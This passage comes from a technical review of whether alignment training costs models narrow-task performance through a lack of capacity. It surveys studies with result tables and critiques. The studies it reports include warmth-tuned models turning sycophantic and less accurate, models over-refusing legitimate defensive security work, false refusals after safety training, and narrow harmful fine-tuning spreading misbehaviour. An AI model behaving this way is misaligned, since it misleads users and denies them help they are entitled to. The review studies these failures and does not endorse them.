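Two texts in the same language share the language vector u, so their similarity changes from s to (s + r²)/(1 + r²). This rises with s, so each text's neighbours in that language stay in the same order. The language vectors must be far enough apart to distinguish, but close enough that a text stays nearer to its translations than to anything else. The number of vectors that meet both conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

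The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts, and it leaves out the bits a model needs in its weights to learn each language's words. A narrow task and a set of values may share much less than two languages do, because a routing label is not a translation of a moral principle.

Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer models of fixed width on up to 100 languages. They varied whether total training grew with the number of languages, whether languages got equal or realistic shares of the data, and whether the test covered all the languages or a fixed ten. In four of the eight combinations, every measure got worse as they added languages. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved, and these were generally the cases where the tested languages kept plenty of data. When the ten fixed languages kept all their data while up to 90 others were added,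 quality stayed roughly stable even though the models were no wider, so much of the apparent loss from adding languages to these models came from having less data per language.

### Higher rank and separate adapters

Adapters should make this easier to test, because a developer can raise the rank without changing the base model. The rank experiments so far provide little evidence that more capacity removes the loss. Chen and colleagues found no steady trend between ranks 4 and 128 when every run used the same number of examples, and Khan's single adapter for twelve emotions scored lower at rank 32 than at rank 4.

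Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute interference in multi-task tuning to conflicting gradients in shared parameters in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*. They found that 15 tasks mostly activated the same neurons and parameters. Tasks overlapped even in a model with eight small adapters to choose from, though some sharing was unavoidable because each task used four of them. Their method splits the weights into adapters that are perpendicular to one another and keeps them that way during training. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, it scored an average of 2.68 points higher than the best earlier method.

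Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Not Enough*, compared extra rank directly with separate adapters. They used two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (experts), and gave each expert its own adapter. They trained on Python code alone, then on mixtures with 20% or 50% biomedical text or mathematics, and measured perplexity on unseen code. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

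They tried three kinds of adapter. Ordinary LoRA had a fixed rank of 16. DR-LoRA raised the rank of selected experts' adapters during training. Their own method, SpawnLoRA, added small sub-adapters to an expert when, for some time, its main adapter had not changed and the losses on the two kinds of text had been far apart. Each sub-adapter has a gate that switches it off for some inputs. Biomedical tokens that leave the gate closed can't change that sub-adapter, so it can still specialise in code.

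| Model and added text | Adapter | Code only | 20% added | 50% added | 50% ÷ code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-tiny-MoE, biomedical | LoRA | 391.55 | 613.05 | 1,074.72 | 2.74 |
| | DR-LoRA | 505.86 | 837.28 | 1,633.95 | 3.23 |
| | SpawnLoRA | 425.79 | 618.03 | 1,039.73 | 2.44 |
| OLMoE, biomedical | LoRA | 50.49 | 61.17 | 110.14 | 2.18 |
| | DR-LoRA | 58.78 | 67.12 | 125.39 | 2.13 |
| | SpawnLoRA | 47.49 | 42.64 | 80.48 | 1.69 |
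| OLMoE, mathematics | LoRA | 28.33 | 31.96 | 40.80 | 1.44 |
| | DR-LoRA | 28.56 | 31.79 | 39.36 | 1.38 |
| | SpawnLoRA | 28.44 | 29.47 | 36.26 | 1.27 |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that a higher shared rank can make interference worse. They measure interference by subtracting the code-only perplexity, which makes DR-LoRA look worse than LoRA on biomedical text in both models at the 50% mixture. But DR-LoRA started from a higher perplexity, and equal increases in loss multiply perplexity by equal factors, so the ratio in the last column is a fairer measure. By that ratio, DR-LoRA did worse than LoRA on Phi-tiny-MoE but slightly better on OLMoE. DR-LoRA also adapted more of each expert's weight matrices and used a different dropout setting, so rank was not the only difference.

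To find the cause of the interference, Chowdhury and colleagues checked whether code and biomedical text used the same experts in Phi-tiny-MoE. They found little overlap, with the number of experts that both used, divided by the number that either used, averaging 0.056. They also found that the two gradients in the adapters were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.002. In their view, the two kinds of text interfere because their unrelated updates compete for a few directions in the same adapter.

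The measurements don't establish this. Perpendicular gradients do not conflict in the usual sense. Two unrelated vectors with over a million entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, and gradients that fall on different experts' adapters have an inner product of exactly zero. The cosine measured on a single OLMoE expert is more informative. It was −0.42 with LoRA, a clear conflict, and +0.11 with SpawnLoRA.

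SpawnLoRA's advantage does not come from its total number of parameters. On OLMoE, its extra parameters would only raise ordinary LoRA's rank from 16 to about 17. In a single run with mathematics, rank 17 reduced the interference by 6% at the 20% mixture and by 2% at the 50% mixture. Chowdhury and colleagues report reductions of 83% and 44% for SpawnLoRA, although their table implies 72% and 37%.

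However, the rank-17 adapter spreads its extra parameters over all 64 experts, while SpawnLoRA puts them in the one where it detects trouble. Ten sub-adapters of rank 8 can add 80 directions to that expert's original 16. A shortage of capacity in that expert could therefore still be part of the problem. Ruling this out would require a comparison with an ordinary adapter of rank 96 in that expert alone.

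Some of the loss came from the mixtures containing less code, rather than from interference. Chowdhury and colleagues trained LoRA on code alone, using only as much code as each mathematics mixture contained. Perplexity rose from 28.51 to 30.29 for the 20% mixture and to 35.44 for the 50% mixture. With the mathematics included, it rose to 32.07 and 40.54. Having less code therefore accounted for half of the increase for the 20% mixture and 58% for the 50% mixture.

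### The pattern each cause predicts

A loss that shrinks as models grow is consistent with several causes, so the useful predictions are the more specific ones.

| Cause | Larger model or higher rank, same data | Change that should help without more capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of capacity | Loss disappears, at a size that grows with the amount of data | None, unless the tasks can share more |
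| Too little training on the task | Loss mostly remains | More examples of the task |
| Gradient conflict | Loss can remain while the tasks share weights | Separate weights, or updates with the opposed parts removed |
| Forgetting | Loss may shrink, since large models seem to forget less | Old examples mixed into later training |
| Suppression | No fixed pattern | A better prompt, or brief retraining |

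The results from Shaham and colleagues' translation models come closest to matching the specific prediction for capacity. But those models were small and learned from scratch on millions of examples, whereas alignment training usually starts with a much larger pretrained model and uses far less data. The adapter studies are nearer to that situation, and in them the amount of task data and the separation of the tasks mattered more than rank. The results from Bai and colleagues' small models are consistent with at least three rows of the table.

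None of these size comparisons included a control run with unrelated text in place of the value data. A team with a router could add that control and borrow the translation design. The team would train adapters of two sizes, giving the larger one proportionally more routing examples and value data, and then increase the share of value data until routing got worse. If capacity is the cause, routing should start to get worse at about the same share for both adapters.

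## Narrow tasks that matter for safety

Routing is a convenient task for testing the capacity claim, but safety work depends on other narrow tasks, such as predicting how people will behave, correcting users' false beliefs, refusing dangerous requests and spotting harmful messages.

After alignment training, a model can do worse at one of these tasks in three ways. It can lose the ability to do the task. It can keep the ability but decline the task or give a different answer, which is a loss of willingness. Or it can lose calibration, so its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Only a loss of ability could come from a shortage of capacity.

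### Predicting people

A model that plays the user in a safety test has to predict what people actually do, including when they behave badly. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of openly available models at this task. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and the same developer's aligned version. Most of the aligned versions had learned from both demonstrations and human preferences, so this study tests broader alignment training than Yuan's does.

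The data were 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's messages about quality. The other games were a price negotiation and two matrix games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. The people were playing against language models, though nobody told them so for certain.

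Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history so far, and read off the probability it assigned to each possible next word. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the prediction was

p = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)].

A model's score was the correlation between these predictions and people's choices. The table shows how often each model in a pair scored higher. The totals vary because the comparison excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well or either model put too little probability on the permitted words.

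| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base models still won by about five to one whether both models received plain text or both received the aligned model's chat format, so prompt format does not explain their advantage. The counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, because 97 of the 235 comparisons come from one model family, Qwen.

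The explanation that Shapira and colleagues offer is that alignment training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour people approve of. In games played once, people's choices are fairly close to what game theory recommends, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to those recommendations than the base models' were. Over several rounds, people retaliate and bluff, which raters seldom reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀ ends at

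π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a 30% chance that a player accepts a mean offer. If r/β is 2 higher for accepting than for rejecting, the odds of accepting rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the prediction becomes 76%.

A shift of that kind cannot fully explain the lower correlation. If the shift were the same in every situation, the predictions would stay in the same order, and the correlation would fall much only if many predictions ended up close to 0 or 1. Comparing the order of the predictions with people's choices would show whether the aligned models had only become too confident that people cooperate or had become worse at telling situations apart.

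Shapira and colleagues argue that the aligned models still have the relevant knowledge, because general forgetting would have made them worse at one-shot games and lotteries too. This is good evidence against a uniform loss, but a shortage of capacity could be selective if it first displaces whatever contributes least to the training objective, as it did in the toy networks. Prompting the models to predict what a human would do did not restore the skill, and base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Worked examples or brief retraining would be a stronger test of whether the knowledge survives.

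The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with a shortage of capacity, which should ease as models grow. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation between base and aligned models grew from 0.22 for models under three billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The gap also grew with model size in negotiation and matrix games. Larger base models may have had more skill to lose, and their developers may have trained them harder, but neither would make capacity the cause.

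### Accuracy under pressure

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on a single trait, warmth. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned the models, which ranged from the eight-billion-parameter Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

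The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points in medicine and 4.9 in general knowledge, and averaged 7.43 across the tests. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is not this average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user deferred to the model. When the user stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

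Several controls suggest that the models had not lost knowledge:

- **General ability.** Scores on broad knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Refusals.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a general weakening of safety training does not explain the errors.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
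- **A cold style.** Three of the models also trained on the same conversations rewritten to be blunt and neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower.
- **A prompt instead of training.** Asking three original models to be warm also made them less accurate, though less consistently. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b.

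Testing the capacity claim requires a control trained on unrelated text, and the cold models come close to that. For the two open models, the adapter rank and training settings were the same. If learning a new style used up capacity needed for facts, the cold style should have done similar damage, unless it takes much less capacity to store. The prompt result is even stronger evidence against this explanation because no weights changed, as in Askell and colleagues' experiment.

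Most of this loss is a loss of willingness, meaning that the model has the right answer but gives another. Errors also rose on plain questions in which the user expressed no belief, so the cause isn't only a reluctance to contradict people. The controls leave a little doubt about whether the models kept their ability, because MMLU uses different questions in a multiple-choice format. A more direct test would be to ask the warm models the same medical questions with an instruction to answer bluntly. Only Llama-8b may have lost ability. It was the smallest of the five models, as a shortage of capacity would predict, but fine-tuning may also damage small models more easily for other reasons.

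### Truthfulness and refusal

Training for one safety property can weaken another. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) examined two existing methods for improving truthfulness. Both made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful but also led it to answer more harmful requests.

Mahmoud and colleagues made a third adjustment themselves, which shows how steep the trade-off can be. At one strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, and the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. At the greatest strength, accuracy reached 26.1% and the model answered 74.8% of harmful requests. The researchers attribute the trade-off to components of the model that serve both truthfulness and refusal.

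The model lost its willingness to refuse, and a shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on commonsense questions, first with an ordinary adapter and then with a method that protects refusal.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Commonsense and language tests (average) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
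|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.15% | 34.8% | 0.77% |
| Ordinary adapter | 76.37% | 33.2% | 2.88% |
| Refusal protected | 75.09% | 36.5% | 0.58% |

With protection, a model of the same size kept nearly all of the new skill, refused as reliably as before and was slightly more truthful, so it evidently had enough capacity for all three.

The harmful answers may be more common than the table shows. Mahmoud and colleagues counted them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that missed about a third of harmful items in another test.

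### Judging and moderation

That test comes from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which compares general models with guards, models trained specifically to flag unsafe content. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and asked six general models whether to flag each one. Four guards judged the same items, except for a set of moral judgements that fell outside their task.

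Several of the guards share a base model with one of the general models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and ShieldGemma is based on Gemma 2. This allows comparisons between guards and general models of the same size and origin. Hu reports that every guard's false-alarm rate was below the general models' average of 32.9%.

| Starting model | Version | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
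|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General assistant | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| | Reasoning model | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | Below 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General assistant | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| | ShieldGemma | Below 32.9% | 50.2% |

The Llama assistant flagged almost everything, so overall it was barely better than guessing. The reasoning model, which learned from a larger model's answers and works through the question before deciding, got 81.5% of the items right. A network of that size therefore has enough capacity to moderate much better than the assistant did.

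*GLiGuard* (2026) provides further evidence that moderation needs little capacity. Its guard model is 23 to 90 times smaller than competing guards, but scores within 1.7 points of the best of them at judging prompts. It also sorts text into 14 kinds of harm and recognises 11 kinds of attempt to get around safety training. Because a model devoted to moderation doesn't have to keep any other skills, this shows only that the task itself needs little capacity.

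Part of the general models' trouble was that all six were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a single number, its temperature. For the Llama assistant the best temperature was 9, which turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 62%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, depending on the model. It left every decision unchanged, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%. Since one number per model largely fixes the overconfidence, it is not a sign that the models lack capacity.

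Hu tested no base models, so these results cannot show that alignment training caused either the false alarms or the overconfidence. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which calibration got worse over successive stages of tuning. Some of the errors came from the form of the question. Replacing the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the main direction of error in four of the 12 model and benchmark combinations Hu tried.

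Specialised training can also make performance worse. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky, using the network's own rules. On 1,000 random posts, a version of Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the harmful posts and raises few false alarms.) Llama Guard still did worse with the full policy in its prompt, whereas detailed rules helped the general models considerably.

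Human reviewers judged only 27 of those posts unsafe, so the exact scores are uncertain. If the difference is real, training on one fixed list of harms made the model worse at applying a different one. The guard may have lost the ability to follow a new policy, or it may still have that ability but default to the list it was trained on. Majumdar and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the training was narrow, so a large set of values can't have caused the loss.

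### Defensive security work

Refusals can also stop people from doing safety work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%.

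| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Refusals were most common on tasks that resemble attacks, which suggests a loss of willingness. A lack of capacity would more likely lead to poor answers than to refusals. But Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, and some of that advice may have come from a model that did not know the answer. Reporting outright refusals separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

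These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also has no comparison with models that had not been through safety training, so it shows how often aligned models refuse but not how much alignment training changed that rate. A refusal can do as much harm as a loss of ability, especially when the user is an automated defender, which may leave the work undone where a person could do it another way.

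The same problem arises in moderation, where a model may have to rewrite a hateful post in neutral language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal as false whenever the request is acceptable, however hateful the text. It also counts replies that complete the task but add moralising comments as false refusals. The same model would show a smaller loss on a benchmark with a narrower definition.

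### How well safety skills last

Safety training is often followed by other training, so it also matters how well models retain safety skills. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a task testing a general capability and a task testing a safety skill, one after the other, in both orders. Every task had 2,261 examples, and each stage lasted 100 steps.

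The capability tasks were answering school science questions and two sets of commonsense questions, the second with only yes-or-no answers. The safety tasks were labelling statements about social groups as toxic or not, answering questions designed to reveal social bias, and responding well to criticism of an unsafe reply. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on the first task when it learned the second. Negative numbers are gains.

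| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost when learned first | Safety lost when learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Toxicity | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| Science | Bias | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| Science | Responding to criticism | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| Commonsense | Toxicity | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| Commonsense | Bias | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| Commonsense | Responding to criticism | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| Commonsense, yes or no | Toxicity | 9.29 | 38.05 |
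| Commonsense, yes or no | Bias | 7.37 | 13.52 |
| Commonsense, yes or no | Responding to criticism | −1.00 | 4.36 |

The safety skill dropped more than the capability in all nine pairs, with average drops of 17.9 and 3.8 points. In six pairs, safety training lowered the capability by about a point or less, which is poor support for the idea that it routinely crowds out narrow tasks.

The order of training strongly affected the model's final bias score, even though the model had the same material to learn either way. When it learned science first and the bias questions second, it ended with 76.2% on science and 97.7% on bias. In the opposite order, it scored 77.6% on science but only 54.6% on bias. The first result shows that the model has room for both skills, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain the low bias score in the second.

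This argument does not cover every pair. Whichever task it learned first, the model did not end with high scores on both the commonsense and bias questions. The same was true of the yes-or-no questions and toxicity. The model might lack the capacity for both tasks in these pairs, or training on the second task might overwrite what it learned from the first. Training on both tasks at once would help distinguish these explanations.

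Retraining suggests that the model still had much of the safety ability it seemed to have lost. After the second stage, Ung and colleagues trained the model again on 5% of the original safety data, about 113 examples, and safety performance nearly returned to its earlier level. Performance on the capability task fell only slightly. As with the refusals in Zheng and colleagues' work, though, some of the recovery could be the model quickly learning the behavior again.

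Ung and colleagues suggest that safety skills fade faster because training leaves them at a sharper minimum, meaning one with higher curvature. Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper minima than the capability tasks, and across all six tasks sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Six tasks is a small sample, but the explanation is consistent with the order effect and doesn't require a limit on capacity. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting, as expected if curvature is the cause.

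The losses were also uneven across social groups. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the accuracy lost on items about one group minus the accuracy lost overall. It was largest when the yes-or-no commonsense questions followed the toxicity task. Overall accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points, but for statements about Muslims it fell by 48. Muslims were also the worst-affected group after the other two capability tasks. The fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of examples for each group, so a shortage there doesn't explain the difference, but the groups may have been unequally represented in pretraining.

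## Training arrangements that try to keep both

Ung and colleagues restored most of a lost safety skill with about 113 examples, but developers would rather avoid the loss. To keep both the values and the narrow task performance, they can mix examples of both into one training run, train on them at different times, store them in different weights, or train separate models and combine them afterwards. Most of these arrangements leave the final model the same size, so success with one of those is further evidence against a shortage of capacity.

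### Mixing in examples

Mixing examples of an old skill into later training helps prevent forgetting, because the loss rises if the model gets worse at that skill. A narrow task needs few such examples because its inputs are similar, but values apply to almost any input, so a small set of examples can't cover the full range.

In *Selective Generalization*, a project from spring 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested how well a small set of alignment examples can keep a narrow behaviour from spreading. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which also makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. They wanted the model to give bad advice only about medicine, as a test case for any behaviour that developers want in one context and nowhere else. Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into the training data was not enough to contain the misbehaviour.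 Giving these examples more weight kept the model aligned on other topics, but it then learned the medical behaviour less well.

The same examples helped more when Azarbal and colleagues used them to penalise the model for diverging from its original answers, measured by KL divergence. This penalty gave a better trade-off than more elaborate methods such as gradient projection. It may help more than ordinary training on the examples because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token at each position, whereas an ordinary training example supplies only one correct token.

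In a toy version, a two-billion-parameter model learned a rule that assigns one of three colours to each pair of a point and a trigger word, with the words drawn from seven categories. Azarbal and colleagues then trained it on examples that swapped two of the colours, all using words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had presumably applied the swap everywhere rather than run out of capacity for the old rule. Adding one word from a second category to the training data restored accuracy on that word and little else. Adding five words from that category also improved accuracy on categories absent from the data.

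Alignment examples protect best against failures that resemble them. Another model from the same researchers was trained on arithmetic questions in which the user was always right, and it learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Only examples of correcting a user's arithmetic stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers to the same kind of question. Alignment data therefore has to be broad to protect values in many situations, and that breadth raises the concern about capacity.

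### Safety rewards alongside reasoning tasks

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined mixing with reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned reasoning models on 100 safety examples. In the main stage, each model wrote its own answers to harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored them on four points:

- whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety;
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content;
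- whether the two agree;
- whether the answer offers something useful besides a refusal.

The same updates included mathematics, programming and general questions with checkable answers, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sun and colleagues also projected out the part of the safety gradient that opposed the reasoning gradient.

The table compares average scores on five reasoning and knowledge tests before and after supervised training on STAR-1, one of the datasets that Xie and colleagues reworded.

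| Model size | Before safety training | After SAVeR² | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 43.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 61.46 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 68.70 |

The SAVeR² and STAR-1 results don't support the capacity claim. The smallest model lost no performance on average with SAVeR², and the loss from STAR-1 grows with model size, from 2.5 points to 4.7.

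Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. These scores fit a test of 166 problems, which would mean the model solved ten fewer, and some of that drop could be chance. Accuracy fell further, to 30.13%, when they left out the reasoning tasks, and to 32.53% when they left out only the projection. Including the reasoning tasks therefore protected programming at least as well as the projection did.

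False refusals are a clearer drawback of SAVeR². The original model refused 4.67% of harmless requests on average across three tests. After SAVeR² training, it refused 47.67% without the harmless requests in the training data and 22.33% with them. Adding those requests lowered its average safety score from 98.99 to 96.05. For developers who count a false refusal as a failed task, SAVeR² reduces task performance even with the harmless requests included.

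### Putting the values in earlier

When values and the task are trained in separate stages, the values usually come first so that no later training overwrites the task. The danger of this order is that later training can wear the values away, as *Helpfulness Hurts* showed.

*Alignment Pretraining* put value documents into pretraining itself. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with about 1% of the text made up of synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems that face high-stakes choices and act well. In test scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, the model trained with these documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. The values mostly persisted after both models went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest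 and harmless behaviour, the rates were then 9% with the documents and 34% without.

Two variants used about a tenth as many value documents. One added them only in the last tenth of pretraining. The other added them in a short final stage of a billion tokens, half of which were replayed from earlier training. After the later training, the final-stage variant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% when value documents were included throughout.

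The benchmark loss averages two to four points but varies widely between tests. All scores below are percentages measured after the later training.

| Test | No added documents | Documents throughout | Last tenth only | Final stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
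| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |

Scores on school science and physical common sense each fell 11 points when the documents appeared throughout training. The paper describes MMLU scores as largely consistent, but they fell six points in both variants that added the documents late. Those variants had far less value text than the first model but lost more on MMLU, so timing seems to have mattered more than amount. Forgetting explains this more easily than a shortage of capacity does.

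The differences may also be partly noise, because pretraining was too expensive to repeat with other random seeds. The researchers also suggest that almost any addition might make their ordinary web text less suitable, because it came from a collection tuned to do well on several of these tests. They trained another model on the same number of documents about misaligned AI systems, which would be a good control for the amount of added text, but their benchmark table omits it.

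### Averaging models and merging adapters

Weights offer a way to combine skills after training has finished. If θ₀ is a model before alignment training and θ₁ the same model afterwards, a developer can use

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁,

with a between 0 and 1. This undoes part of every change, in the hope that the old skills return faster than the new behaviour disappears. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found in 2023 that such averages gave a better trade-off than the other methods it compared.

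Merging separately trained adapters extends the idea to many tasks. Training each adapter separately prevents conflicts between their gradients, although the resulting weight changes can still conflict when a developer adds them together. In *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared several merging methods on ten tests of common sense, question answering, programming and reasoning. In their main method, they sorted the training instructions into ten clusters of similar text, trained an adapter on each, and merged the ten. In a further step, they stacked the adapters into a three-dimensional array and broke it down into shared components to remove duplication.

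| Arrangement | Phi-3 (3B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| One adapter trained on everything | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| One adapter per task, averaged | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Ten clustered adapters, merged | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| The same, with shared components | 69.1 | 65.0 |

Phi-3 performed worse with the single adapter trained on everything than with no adapter. About two thirds of that loss came from one programming test, where accuracy fell from 61.1% to 52.9%. Mistral improved with the same training. This is consistent with a shortage of capacity, since Phi-3 is the smaller model, but the Phi-3 version had already been instruction-tuned and the Mistral version had not. Phi-3 therefore had tuned skills to lose, and Su and colleagues suggest forgetting as the cause.

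The gain from clustering is also inconclusive, because it could come from either of two effects. Keeping unlike tasks apart reduces conflict during training, and the merged change can have up to ten times the rank of a single adapter. In Khan's experiment with emotions, random groups did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. Su and colleagues did not include any values among their tasks.

Merging has since become less favored for training large models. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that averaging and similar methods often produce a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain degrades another. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes merging's gains on large language models as less reliable and uses a merged model only as the starting point for distillation.

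### Distilling specialists into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the form that several laboratories adopted in 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, they train a separate specialist for each domain and then proceed as follows:

1. The student writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. A fixed rule picks the specialist for that kind of prompt.
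3. At each position in the answer, the specialist supplies its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the specialist over all possible next tokens.

Each specialist is trained separately on its own domain, which avoids conflict between skills during the hardest part of training. The specialists are then distilled into one student, using a loss that is greatest where the student gives high probability to tokens that the specialist gives low probability. The student still has to fit every skill into one set of weights, so distillation cannot get round a capacity limit.

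The laboratories' reasons for the method mostly concern the training data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one student, including specialists for safety, human preference and abstaining from answers. Training the student on its own answers gives it guidance on its own mistakes, which it would not get by only copying text the specialists wrote. It should also limit forgetting, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

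*Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists and compares only the probability of the token the student chose, which takes little compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) found this shortcut noisy and often unstable, and compares the probabilities of all tokens instead.

### A comparison at one model size

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on the same three-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming and following instructions. All the methods started from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of the three domains. The score is the average over the domains, and the last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement over the starting model that each method achieved.

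| Arrangement | Models in use | Score | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Specialists averaged | 1 | 27.87 | 33% |
| Plain distillation | 1 | 28.05 | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 1 | 28.96 | 49% |
| Specialists' changes added together | 1 | 30.46 | 72% |
| Corrected distillation | 1 | 31.24 | 83% |
| Separate specialists | 3 | 32.35 | 100% |

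When Gao and colleagues used plain distillation, one model recovered only about a third of what three models could do, and instruction following suffered most. They traced the shortfall to the training signal rather than to a capacity limit. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers are short, so they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens that the loss averages over. The model also learned the domains at different speeds, and some of the scores in each update were out of date. Correcting all three problems raised the instruction-following score from 43.64 to 49.58, nearly level with the 49.80 of a student trained on that domain alone.

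The corrected model had no more parameters than the first, so limited capacity can explain at most the small gap that remained. This is some of the best evidence against the capacity explanation, although it comes from a single student model and values were not among the domains.

The finding also matters when a narrow task is mixed with value data. Suppose half the examples are routing queries with five-token labels and half are dialogues with 500-token replies. If the loss is averaged over tokens, routing gets only about 1% of the weight. Giving each task a fixed share of the loss would correct this imbalance without adding capacity. The imbalance can't explain why Yuan's router failed, because its second training stage contained no routing examples.

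### Beam's two teachers

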